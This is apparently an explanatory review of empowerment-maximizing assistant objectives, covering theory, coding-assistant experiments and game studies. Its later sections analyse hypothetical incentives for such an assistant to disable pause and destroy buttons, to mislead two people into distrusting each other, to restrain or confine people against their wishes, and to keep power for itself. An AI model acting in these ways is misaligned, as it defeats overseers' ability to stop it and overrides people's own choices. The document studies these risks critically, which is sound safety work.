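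Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant might sometimes mislead people about each other. If everyone would do better by cooperating, but each person would cheat if they knew the others might, false beliefs could increase everyone's power. They suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and the assistant's best model of it. Without such a penalty, the objective rewards accurate expectations only when they help people attain their goals.

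### Following social norms

Norms make people predictable to each other without anyone having to promise anything. If people in a hospital corridor keep to the right, a nurse who expects this can hurry round a corner, but a robot that keeps to the left will get in the way.

Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would tend to follow norms that help most people attain most goals, such as keeping to the right. If most people expect others to follow such a norm, they will usually do better by following it too. An assistant that models this correctly will predict that people will keep to the right, and will do the same to avoid collisions. In the 2025 paper, they add that if people follow a norm out of habit, the assistant would even commit to following it, to make one-to-one encounters easier. They offer these hypotheses without formal analysis.

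They expect an assistant that maximizes channel capacity to ignore norms. This is plausible for the choice *between* conventions. A robot that always keeps left is as consistent as one that always keeps right, and channel capacity is calculated as if the person could take advantage of either. But a robot that switched sides at random would add noise to the person's channel, so an assistant that maximizes channel capacity has a reason to pick one side and stick to it.

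The argument gives little guidance on norms that help some people at the expense of others. Suppose junior staff, by custom, never use a certain lift. If the assistant follows the custom, senior staff can rely on finding the lift free, but junior staff lose an option. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives extra weight to people with little power, which might lead the assistant to break the custom. Whether it did would depend on how many people the custom affected and how much each gained or lost.

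### What predictability can cost

Someone who wants a particular lamp can do better with four erratic buttons than with two reliable ones. If all four lamps are equally likely to be the one they want, and they get one try, the erratic panel succeeds 70% of the time. The reliable panel succeeds 50% of the time, because it controls only two of the four lamps. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity, or goal-attainment power with $\zeta = 2$, would still choose the reliable panel.

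Reliability can justify this loss if the person needs to make longer plans. If each step works 70% of the time, a three-step plan succeeds only 34% of the time, while a plan built from reliable steps always works. But someone whose local bus runs on most days would not want an assistant to replace it with perfect service somewhere else.

People also sometimes want not to know what will happen, as when they put a music collection on shuffle. Having shuffle as an option can add to a person's empowerment, but the variety of songs it plays does not, because that variety counts as leftover uncertainty in $H(S \mid A)$. If the assistant could replace shuffle with a fixed playlist for each button, the person's empowerment would increase. Goal-attainment power can do better, because a goal can be a broad set of states, such as "some song is playing that I haven't heard this week", which shuffle could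 reliably attain. But the designer would have to put such goals on the list, and the states would have to record what the person had heard.

The most serious problem arises when the noise comes from another person. Suppose the two buttons misfire 10% of the time because a housemate sometimes operates the same lamps. The assistant can gain the same 0.47 bits by locking the housemate out as by repairing a faulty wire. If its objective includes only the person it assists, it has no reason to treat the housemate differently from the wire. Yang and colleagues have measured the losses that bystanders can suffer.

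Counting everyone's power helps in this case. With $\zeta = 2$, the person who succeeds 90% of the time has 0.70 bits of power. Suppose the housemate has 1 bit, from a sure choice between two outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power, with $\xi = 1$, gives a total of −0.16. If the assistant locks the housemate out, leaving them only one outcome, the person's power rises to 1 bit but the housemate's drops to 0, and the total falls to −0.58. The assistant would therefore not lock the housemate out.

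Even so, other people's freedom counts partly against each person's empowerment. To work out what one person can attain, Heitzig and Potham's assistant averages over the goals that everyone else might have. The more varied a housemate's possible choices are, the harder it may be for the person to rely on the lamps, the kitchen or a quiet evening. The assistant therefore has some reason to steer everyone in the house towards fixed routines, as long as each of them gains more from the others' regularity than they lose in options of their own.

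## Standing back and leaving decisions to the person

An assistant can give a person what they want and still reduce their empowerment to zero. Suppose a person orders one of four dinners each evening and the assistant cooks whatever they order, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment. One evening the person wants soup, and the assistant would make soup whatever they ordered. They get the dinner they wanted, but their order has no effect on it, so their empowerment is 0 bits.

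The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is 0 whenever the person's action doesn't affect the outcome, so the person has no empowerment, however good that outcome is. Even a partial takeover reduces empowerment, which falls to 0.81 bits if the assistant ignores half of the orders at random and serves soup instead. Goal-attainment power also drops from 2 bits to 0 when the assistant always makes soup, because the person can then get only one of the four dinners.

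The objective therefore gives the assistant a reason to leave some things to the person, even when it could do them well by itself. Ellis and colleagues argue that the usual training methods, such as imitating experts or rewarding the assistant for achieving an inferred goal, often teach it to finish the task alone instead.

### Doing the work without making the choice

The measure depends on whether the person affects the result, and it doesn't penalize the assistant for working hard. In the dinner example, the assistant does all the cooking whether or not it follows the order.

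This complicates the earlier contrast between clearing a blocked hallway and carrying the person down it, in which being carried left them with 0 bits during the trip. Suppose the person can walk to the far end of the cleared hallway, stop halfway or stay where they are, which gives them 1.58 bits. If the robot carries them but obeys the commands "go", "stop" and "back", they can reach the same three places, so they again have 1.58 bits. For someone who can't walk, clearing the hallway adds nothing, while a robot they can steer adds all 1.58 bits. Du and colleagues accept that either kind of help may be appropriate, depending on the situation, and say the boundary between assisting with a task and solving it for someone is unclear.

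The objective also doesn't rule out carrying someone who has no say in it. Suppose carrying takes two steps, during which the person has 0 bits, and leaves them with 3 bits afterwards. Clearing takes six steps, also at 0 bits, but leaves them with 3.2 bits because they can also come back. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying scores 24.3 and clearing scores 17.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying scores 294 and clearing scores slightly higher, at 301. A temporary takeover can therefore score higher than the alternative if it is quick and the person regains control afterwards.

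### Why predictable steps are cheap to take over

Most tasks contain some steps that matter to the measure and many that hardly do. Mutual information is symmetric, so as well as subtracting from the uncertainty about the outcome, we can subtract from the uncertainty about the action:

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S) \le H(A)$$

The mutual information between a person's choice and its outcome can't exceed the uncertainty about the choice beforehand. If an observer could already predict the choice, the mutual information is low, however large the consequences. The table shows the limit for a choice between two options.

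| How often the person picks their usual option | Most information the choice can carry |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 70% | 0.88 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

This limit applies to effective empowerment. Under channel capacity, a working choice between two options is always worth 1 bit, even to someone who picks the same one every day. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity therefore has no special reason to take over predictable steps.

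Taking over a predictable step lowers the person's effective empowerment only slightly, and can raise it overall, because the person can use their next action on a step that carries more information. Suppose a person repeatedly makes four choices that go the same way 99% of the time, then one that is equally likely to go either way, and every choice fully determines some later result. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person's effective empowerment totals about 2.3 bits if they make all the choices themselves. If the assistant handles the predictable ones immediately, every action the person takes carries 1 bit, and the total is 10 bits.

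Small losses add up, though. If an assistant fills in 90 independent answers on a form, each of which it can predict with 99% accuracy, the chance that all of them match what the person would have written is only 40%. An assistant that uses this principle needs to limit the combined uncertainty of all the decisions it takes over, as well as the uncertainty of each one.

### Where a coding assistant should stop

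Ellis and colleagues used this idea to build Empower, a method for training language models that suggest code. The assistant proposes some text, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and continues typing. Empower trains the assistant to suggest what the programmer would predictably have written and to stop when the continuation becomes hard to predict.

It needs only existing programs, with no ratings from users:

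1. Cut a program at a random point and treat everything before the cut as what the programmer has written so far.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that really came next. The model does this one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and the probabilities multiply.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and discard the rest.
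4. Train the assistant to suggest the part that remains.

In symbols, if $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far and $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's estimate, the number of tokens to keep is

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left\{ i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \right\}$$

which means that the continuation's probability must be above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next nine tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.3. With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is about 80%. The first five tokens have a total probability of 80.5%, and the sixth lowers it to 32%, so the method keeps five. With $\eta = 4$, the threshold is 6.25%, and it keeps eight.

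The connection with empowerment is approximate. Ellis and colleagues start from effective empowerment but look only at the immediate effect of what the programmer types. They replace the mutual information with its upper limit, $H(A)$, which they estimate from a single example. This replacement may lose nothing here, because a document that contains the typed text reveals what the programmer typed, so $H(A \mid S) = 0$. But the quantity then measures only how unpredictable the text is, regardless of what the text makes the program do.

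A useful side effect of using a single example is that the training text ends just before the programmer does something unusual, even if the model was confident about what would come next. A choice the model gives a 99% probability adds only 0.01 bits to the running total, while one it gives a 1% probability adds 6.64 bits, which is over either threshold.

### Tests with a simulated programmer

The training set contained 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, each with one attempted solution. Gemma-3-27B-it, a language model, wrote the solutions, although Ellis and colleagues present the method as learning from human-written text. They did not remove incorrect solutions. The model that estimated probabilities received the code but not the problem.

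Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models as assistants and tested them on 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Another language model played the programmer, writing up to 10 tokens at a time for at most 50 rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with $\eta = 0.32$. The programmer was Gemma-3-27B-it in the first three columns and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the last three, where it also wrote the training solutions.

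| Assistant's training | Gemma with Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma with Qwen3-8B | Gemma with Qwen3-14B | Llama with Llama-3.1-8B | Llama with Qwen3-8B | Llama with Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 24.9 |
| Trained on the next 20 tokens | 7.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Trained on the next 10 tokens | 6.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
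| Untrained, no limit | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

Empower has the highest success rate in every column, though with Qwen3-8B helping the Llama programmer, its lead over the best untrained version is about the size of the standard error. With Gemma as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted 67% of Empower's suggestions and 65% of those from the untrained assistant with a 10-token limit, but solved nearly three times as many problems with Empower. Short suggestions aren't enough to match Empower, and neither is training on the same programs with a fixed cut-off, so it matters where the assistant stops.

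Ellis and colleagues also used a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct program scores $0.999^{0.1r + 0.5w}$, where $r$ is the number of suggested tokens the programmer read and $w$ is the number they wrote, and an incorrect one scores 0. For example, a correct program scores 0.87 if the programmer read 400 suggested tokens and wrote 200. Empower also did best on this score with all three assistants and both programmers.

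The detailed results don't support the original abstract's claim that Empower increased the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a trained baseline. Compared with training on the next 20 tokens, the average increase across the three assistants is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. One comparison comes close to the claimed average, at 191%. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, omits the claim.

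The published results don't include the programmer working alone, so we can't tell whether Empower improved the programmer's performance or only interfered less than the other assistants did. The simulated programmers were also larger models than the assistants, so leaving the difficult parts to the programmer meant leaving them to the stronger model. That could improve results whether or not empowerment is a good objective. The same policy could lower the success rate when the assistant is the better programmer.

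The simulation also favored cautious suggestions. The programmer couldn't change earlier code, so any mistake it accepted was permanent, and its instructions were not to reject suggestions for being short or minor.

### Tests with 18 people

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two Python problems. Each person spent up to 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One used Empower, and the other was the same untrained Llama-3.1-8B model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

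| Result | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

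The preference for Empower has a reported p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. The differences in acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletions (p = 0.0118) are statistically significant, but the difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

These results are evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts less and guesses less, but they don't show that it helped people get more done. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, whose suggestions were about twice as long. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more of their problem with either one. Participants had also worked on the problem alone before using the assistants, so many probably already had a plan. Compared with someone who doesn't know how to begin,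 someone with a plan has more reason to dislike suggestions that assume a different one.

The threshold was also much looser here than in the simulation. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues chose $\eta = 4$, which allows continuations with an estimated probability as low as 6.25%. Each token can still be fairly predictable, since 20 tokens at 88% each would pass. But the assistant that people liked made larger guesses than the one that did well with simulated programmers, and larger than "completes the obvious and no more" suggests.

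### Following the cook's lead

A programmer can explicitly reject a code suggestion, but in a shared kitchen the assistant has to leave room for the person through its own movements, as it does when it steps out of a doorway after unlocking it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested this in a simplified version of the cooperative video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and deliver it (*Controllable Complementarity*, 2025).

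The cook was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. The assistant used the contrastive method, which rewards the assistant when the cook's current action helps predict what happens later. Myers and colleagues compared this assistant with others that inferred the cook's reward function, used Du and colleagues' earlier method, or moved at random. The table shows the average scores.

| Kitchen layout | Contrastive empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random |
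|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The contrastive method did best in all three kitchens. The strongest baseline overall was the random assistant, which beat reward inference in two kitchens and the earlier empowerment method in all three. The contrastive method beat the random assistant by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in Coordination Ring and 32% in Cramped Room. The random assistant may have done well partly because the cook can make soup alone, but checking this would require a test with an idle assistant.

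In an example from Coordination Ring, the assistant waits for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds one to the same pot. Another pot nearby is almost full, but the assistant leaves it alone.

A calculation shows why this can score well. Suppose the cook is equally likely to start either of two pots, and the assistant's help determines which one becomes soup. If the assistant always follows the cook, where the soup ends up reveals the cook's choice, which gives 1 bit of information. But if it always finishes the fuller pot, the soup ends up there whatever the cook does, which gives 0 bits. Finishing the fuller pot might produce a meal sooner, though. One example also isn't enough to establish how often the assistant waits or how much waiting contributes to its score, and this one comes from the kitchen where the contrastive method scored lowest.

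The imitation cook is a bigger limitation, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), people played with several agents from earlier Overcooked research, including some trained with a model of human play. If a player did something unusual, such as putting plates on several counters, the agents could get stuck in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. This happened even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. Those agents had different objectives, but an assistant that learns to follow an imitation could fail the same way when a real cook behaves differently.

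The score is also a poor measure of whether an assistant leaves anything for the person to do, because a team can score well while the person does very little. In a study with real players in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the artificial agent could complete most of the task alone. The team's performance stayed about the same over time, even though the shares of dishes that the person and the agent delivered varied.

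### Predictable choices that matter

A predictable choice can matter more than an unpredictable one. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a patient will agree to an operation, but has no idea which of two similar shirts they will wear. The decision about the operation carries at most 0.08 bits of information, while the choice of shirt can carry up to 1 bit. If a wrong guess about the operation would be as bad for the patient as losing $10,000, and a wrong guess about the shirt as bad as losing $2, the expected loss from taking over the decision is $100 for the operation and $1 for the shirt. An assistant that takes over predictable choices and leaves unpredictable ones to the patient would decide about the operation, even though taking over that decision has the larger expected loss.

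The full formula can correct half of this mistake. If nothing in the later state depends on which shirt the patient wore, the choice can't be inferred from that state, so the mutual information is zero even though the choice has 1 bit of entropy. Empower can't make this correction because it uses only the entropy. When a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", Empower leaves the name to them, though the program would run identically either way. Neither version can correct the other half, because a predictable choice has low mutual information however much depends on it.

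Channel capacity and goal-attainment power protect the patient's decision about the operation. Both are 1 bit if the patient can reliably choose either option, and 0 if the assistant chooses for them. But Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by what the assistant has learned, which could remove most of this protection. If the assistant gives the likely option 99% of the weight and the other 1%, choosing the likely option for the patient lowers their power by only 0.01 bits.

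Confusing predictability with importance does little harm in a code editor, because a programmer can reject a suggestion in a moment. It would do more harm if the assistant acted without asking. Ellis and colleagues expect that future assistants could identify when a person would predictably take an action and do it for them automatically. The person would then lose the chance to say no in the one case in a hundred where the prediction is wrong.

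How much the assistant leaves to the person also depends on how well it predicts them. If it is only 70% sure what someone will do, it has a reason to wait, but if a better model raises this to 99%, it has a reason to act, even though neither the person nor their situation has changed. In the coding experiments, the model that chose the cut-off wasn't given the problem. A stronger model that was given it could predict much more of the program, so the assistant would learn to write more of it. Under effective empowerment, an assistant that could predict everything a person does would have no reason to leave them any decisions.

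### People who want the job done

Some people don't want the decisions that the objective would leave to them. Suppose a tax return contains 30 independent choices between two options, each evenly balanced and with some lasting effect on the records. The person's answers can carry 30 bits if the assistant asks about every choice, and none if it fills in the return itself. Someone who would accept any legal return and wants the afternoon free would prefer that the assistant fill it in, but empowerment includes the effort of deciding only when that effort takes away actions the person could use for something else. Ellis and colleagues' effort score does include the work of reading and writing, but they used it only to evaluate assistants. Training on it directly would require data from real users or an accurate model of them.

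Experienced programmers often hand over whole tasks. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code. As users gain experience, they tend to stop approving every action, and some let the agent work for more than 40 minutes. They also interrupt it more often, intervening when something looks unusual. These users seem to want to make few routine decisions but still have a reliable way to step in.

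The value of that arrangement depends on how empowerment is defined. Channel capacity includes the ability to interrupt even if the person never uses it. Under effective empowerment, if the person interrupts at only 1% of the steps, the choice between interrupting and carrying on is worth at most 0.08 bits per step. An assistant maximizing effective empowerment would therefore have little reason to preserve a stop button that the person rarely presses, even though rare emergencies are the main reason for having one.

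A person can also keep the right to refuse but gradually stop using it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even a system that can only talk comes to control what happens as its user stops questioning its advice. It therefore isn't enough to check at the outset that no single answer can do much harm, because the system's answers affect how closely the user checks later ones.

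How much this matters probably depends on the subject. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant for signs that users might form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. A threshold based on predictability doesn't distinguish these areas from code. If an assistant can predict someone's reply to an estranged parent as well as it can predict the end of a loop they are writing, it has the same reason to write both.

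## Intervening heavily to protect or sustain the person's power

The objective that gives an assistant a reason to leave decisions to a person can also lead it to overrule them. It favours an intervention whenever the person's empowerment, added up over time, would be higher with the intervention than without it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{act}}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t E^H(S_t)\right] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{hold back}}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t E^H(S_t)\right]$$

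In their work on bystanders, Yang and colleagues define the "local user gain" of an action in almost the same way, as the person's total if the assistant takes that action minus their total under a reference assistant. If the reference assistant does nothing, the assistant intervenes when this gain is positive.

### Pulling someone back from an edge

Suppose a person looking at their phone will walk off a railway platform in three steps. They have 2 bits of empowerment at each step until then and 0 bits afterwards, because a dead person's actions have no effects. The assistant can pull them back and hold them for two steps, during which they have 0 bits, and after that they have 2 bits indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the person's discounted total is 5.4 bits if the assistant does nothing and 16.2 bits if it intervenes.

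Even if the person might stop in time by themselves, pulling them back scores higher when the assistant puts the chance of a fall above 26%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold drops to about 2%, because two steps of restraint then matter little compared with the long future that a death would remove.

Shouting a warning would leave the person free, so it scores 20 if it works. But if the fall is otherwise certain and there is time for only one attempt, shouting must work at least 74% of the time to score higher than pulling, or 98% with the higher discount factor. So an assistant that gives more weight to the future uses force more readily.

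Permanently restraining a person can also score well, for the same reason as boarding up the chute in the earlier house. Suppose a person has 3 bits of empowerment but faces some risk of death at every step, and the assistant could remove the risk by confining them to a place where they have 1 bit. With a discount factor of 0.99, confinement scores higher if the risk is above 2% per step. Under a simple version of Heitzig and Potham's objective, with a reward of $-1/X$ at each step for a person who can attain $X$ goals, the threshold falls to about 0.8%, because this objective gives more weight to low power.

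None of these thresholds depends on whether the person accepts the risk. The assistant treats a mountaineer and someone who has wandered onto a cliff by mistake the same way if they have the same chance of falling and the same other options.

The objective also treats some different outcomes as equally bad. Death, a permanent coma and permanent paralysis without any means of communication all leave the person with 0 bits of empowerment from then on. The objective has no term for pain, so an injury counts only to the extent that it limits what the person can do.

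### Asimov's three laws as channel capacities

In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless this would harm someone, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two duties. To apply these laws, a robot would have to determine what counts as harm and as an order. Salge and Polani proposed replacing each law with a channel capacity, which a robot could in principle calculate from a model of its surroundings.

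| Asimov's law | Salge and Polani's counterpart | Where the channel runs |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm humans or let them come to harm | The person's empowerment | From the person's actions to the person's sensors |
| Obey orders | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to the robot's sensors |
| Protect yourself | The robot's own empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors |

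The clause about inaction needs no separate rule, because doing nothing is one of the robot's options. If a shelf is about to fall on someone, standing still would leave them with little or no empowerment, while catching the shelf would preserve what they had.

Transfer empowerment matches obedience less closely, because a robot that reliably does the opposite of every order scores as well on it as one that obeys.

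Asimov's laws also have a strict order of priority, whereas a set of capacities has none until a designer supplies one. Suppose a robot could save a person from permanently losing 2 bits of empowerment, but only by destroying itself and losing its own 3 bits. Asimov's laws require it to save the person. If it instead maximizes the sum of its own empowerment and the person's, it lets the person come to harm, unless the designer has given the person's empowerment more than one and a half times the weight of the robot's. Salge and Polani supported their proposal with proof-of-principle scenarios, which show that the quantities can produce protective behaviour but give little guidance on how to set such weights.

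### A companion that stays close

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had already tried a weighted combination in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). They wanted video games to have computer-controlled companions that could help a player in situations the designers had not foreseen. Their companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

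$$w_P\,\mathfrak{E}_P + w_C\,\mathfrak{E}_C + w_T\,\mathfrak{E}_{C\to P}$$

where $\mathfrak{E}_P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}_C$ is the companion's own. The term $\mathfrak{E}_{C\to P}$ is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, and the $w$'s are weights.

The channel from companion to player keeps the companion near enough to help. When the companion is on the far side of the map, none of its actions can change the player's empowerment within its planning horizon, so $\mathfrak{E}_P$ gives it no reason to prefer one action over another. If an enemy then attacks the player, the companion is too far away to help. A positive $w_T$ gives it a reason to stay close even when nothing is wrong. An assistant that planned far enough ahead and expected enemies to appear would not need this term.

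The term rewards influence over the player whether or not the player wants it. Suppose a player has 2 bits of empowerment when the companion is far away. If the companion stands beside them in a narrow corridor, it blocks one of their four moves and reduces their empowerment to 1.58 bits, but gains 1 bit of influence. With weights of 1 on the player's empowerment and 0.5 on influence, and with the companion's own empowerment unchanged, standing beside the player scores 2.08, compared with 2 for staying away.

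Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the companion in a simple dungeon game, with separate scenarios for different duties, and judged its behaviour qualitatively. The results are reasonable evidence that protective behaviour can emerge without explicit rules, but they do not show how players would feel about such a companion.

### Helping another agent by force

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent test of an agent that physically moves another agent to raise the other's empowerment. They call an agent "egoistic" if it maximizes its own empowerment and "altruistic" if it maximizes another agent's.

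Their method treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future sensor reading, and everyone else's actions as noise. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate actions as small pushes on a system that would move without them. With one signal and one sensor, empowerment then depends on the ratio of signal to noise, as it did for the drone in the wind. The agents take turns adjusting their hypothetical actions until none can increase its own empowerment by changing them.

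In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent has a motor at its own hinge and senses only its own angle. Empowerment is high near the upright position, so the agents try to get there. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing upright and hold the weak one down through the tendon. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. Neither got upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5.

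Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic and kept the left-hand one egoistic. The left-hand pendulum now reached the upright position over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it was too weak to get there without the stronger right-hand agent's help.

The helper used force, and this helped partly because both agents were maximizing the same quantity. The left-hand agent was already trying to get upright, so pushing it there also served its aim. The experiment did not include a left-hand agent whose goal is to hang down, which the same helper would still have a reason to push up.

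The other experiment uses a simulated flock, in which each agent moves at a constant speed and tends to turn towards the direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control its own turning. Without this control, 125 agents soon moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell because the tendency to follow neighbours left each agent with little control over its own heading. When every agent was egoistic, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

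In the altruistic version, 99 agents maximized the empowerment of a single egoistic leader. The leader's empowerment rose. The leader moved against the rest of the flock, while the other 99 lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction. Their objective included only the leader's empowerment, so it did not penalize this loss. Shah and colleagues report this case briefly, and it involves no people, but it shows how far agents can go to serve one individual when their objective leaves out everyone else.

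### The pause button and the destroy button

An assistant that makes a person more powerful has a reason to keep itself running, even if its objective puts no value on its own survival. Proposition 10 of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper covers an assistant that can enable or disable two buttons. One lets the person pause the assistant and later restart it, and the other destroys it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of parameters, the assistant disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press either button or would lose too much power without the assistant.

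The supplement to their 2025 paper works through an earlier version with numbers. The person can attain $y$ goals while the assistant is running, but only $x$ while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one more goal, since the person might want to use it. At each step, the person has the assistant paused with probability $p$ and, if they can, destroys it with probability $q$. In the numerical example, the assistant's reward at each step is again $-1/X$, where $X$ now includes any working buttons.

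Start with the pause button alone. At each step, having it raises the reward from $-1/y$ to $-1/(y+1)$. But at the next step the assistant may be paused, which lowers the reward from $-1/(y+1)$ to $-1/(x+1)$. The assistant therefore enables the button if

$$\frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{y+1} > \gamma\, p\left(\frac{1}{x+1} - \frac{1}{y+1}\right)$$

The left side is the value of having one more option, and the right side is the expected loss from the person using it. With $y = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives the following thresholds.

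| Chance of choosing a pause at each step | Goals the person must have without the assistant for it to allow the button |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 8 |
| 1% | about 49 |
| 10% | about 91 |

The middle row differs from the published figure. Heitzig and Potham report that with $p$ and $q$ both at 1%, the assistant disables both buttons only if $x$ is below about 1, and conclude that this happens only when the person has very little power without the assistant. Their stated rewards and probabilities don't support this. At $x = 10$, for example, the pause button adds about 0.0001 to the reward at each step, but the expected loss from a pause is about 0.0008, so the assistant disables it. Enabling the destroy button as well would not change this, because it makes the total much worse.

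Pauses are also very short in this model. The person decides again at every step whether to pause the assistant, so with $p$ at 1%, a pause lasts about one step on average. If the person left the assistant off for 100 steps at a time, the threshold would rise from 49 goals to about 97 out of 100, and the assistant would allow the pause button only to someone who hardly needed the assistant.

The destroy button adds even less to the reward, and pressing it permanently ends the assistant's help to the person. If $x$ is 50 and the person would press the button with a probability of 0.1% at each step, the expected loss is about ten times the value of having the option. With $p$ still at 1%, Heitzig and Potham find that the assistant enables the destroy button at $q = 0.1\%$ only if $x$ is at least about 92, and never enables it at $q = 1\%$. At $q = 0.01\%$, the threshold for $x$ falls to about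 50.

So the assistant allows a button when it expects the person to use it rarely enough, and when they could manage well without the assistant. This provides little safety, because the person most needs to stop the assistant when its model of the world is wrong, and the calculation uses the assistant's own estimates of $x$ and $y$. An assistant that wrongly believed it was indispensable would disable both buttons, just as an indispensable one would.

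### Further effects that Heitzig and Potham expect

Heitzig and Potham also hypothesize several behaviours "without formal analysis". They have not proved that an assistant would behave in these ways in general, though their 2025 supplement illustrates some of them with small models.

They expect the assistant to withhold means of self-harm unless it is confident that the person won't use them. In their example, the assistant can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, worth some amount $v$ between 0 and 1 on the scale of attainable goals. Taking it leaves the person with only one attainable goal forever. For a person who otherwise has a large number of goals $x$, and with the same reward as before, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about

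$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{v}{x^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $x = 100$ and $v$ close to 1, this is about one in a million. Because of the $x^2$, the threshold for someone with only 10 goals is about one in ten thousand, so the assistant would accept a hundred times the risk. An extra option counts for more when a person has few, and they also have less to lose. The assistant could therefore be less careful with people who are in danger because they have few options.

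They expect it to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm other people, because the objective gives extra weight to those who would end up with little power.

The assistant might also gain more power than it gives the person. Heitzig and Potham imagine a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls a different aspect of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The assistant hands these over and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that the person can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box had ten switches and four readable labels, after five boxes the person would control 20 aspects of the world and the assistant 30. The assistant has no immediate reason to use its switches, but it would flip them if that were the only way to open the next box.

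A research assistant could end up in a similar position if it made discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem when the person is also gaining power. It matters more if the assistant makes mistakes. They intend it to choose imperfect actions some of the time, as a precaution against pursuing a flawed measure too hard. With enough dangerous switches, it would therefore eventually flip one. They suggest having the assistant plan as if its future actions will be quite error-prone, but act more carefully than that. It would then stop opening boxes sooner and make fewer mistakes.

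Heitzig and Potham also give a numerical example of the incentive to mislead people about each other. Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other always succeeds. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

When both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will refuse, each does best by cooperating, since 1/3 is better than 1/6. Both then cooperate and do better than they expected. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the quantity the assistant tries to minimize is 10 when the beliefs are correct and about 3.6 when they are false. The assistant therefore has a reason to make two people distrust each other. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on false beliefs, which would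 prevent this only if the designer made it large enough to outweigh the gain.

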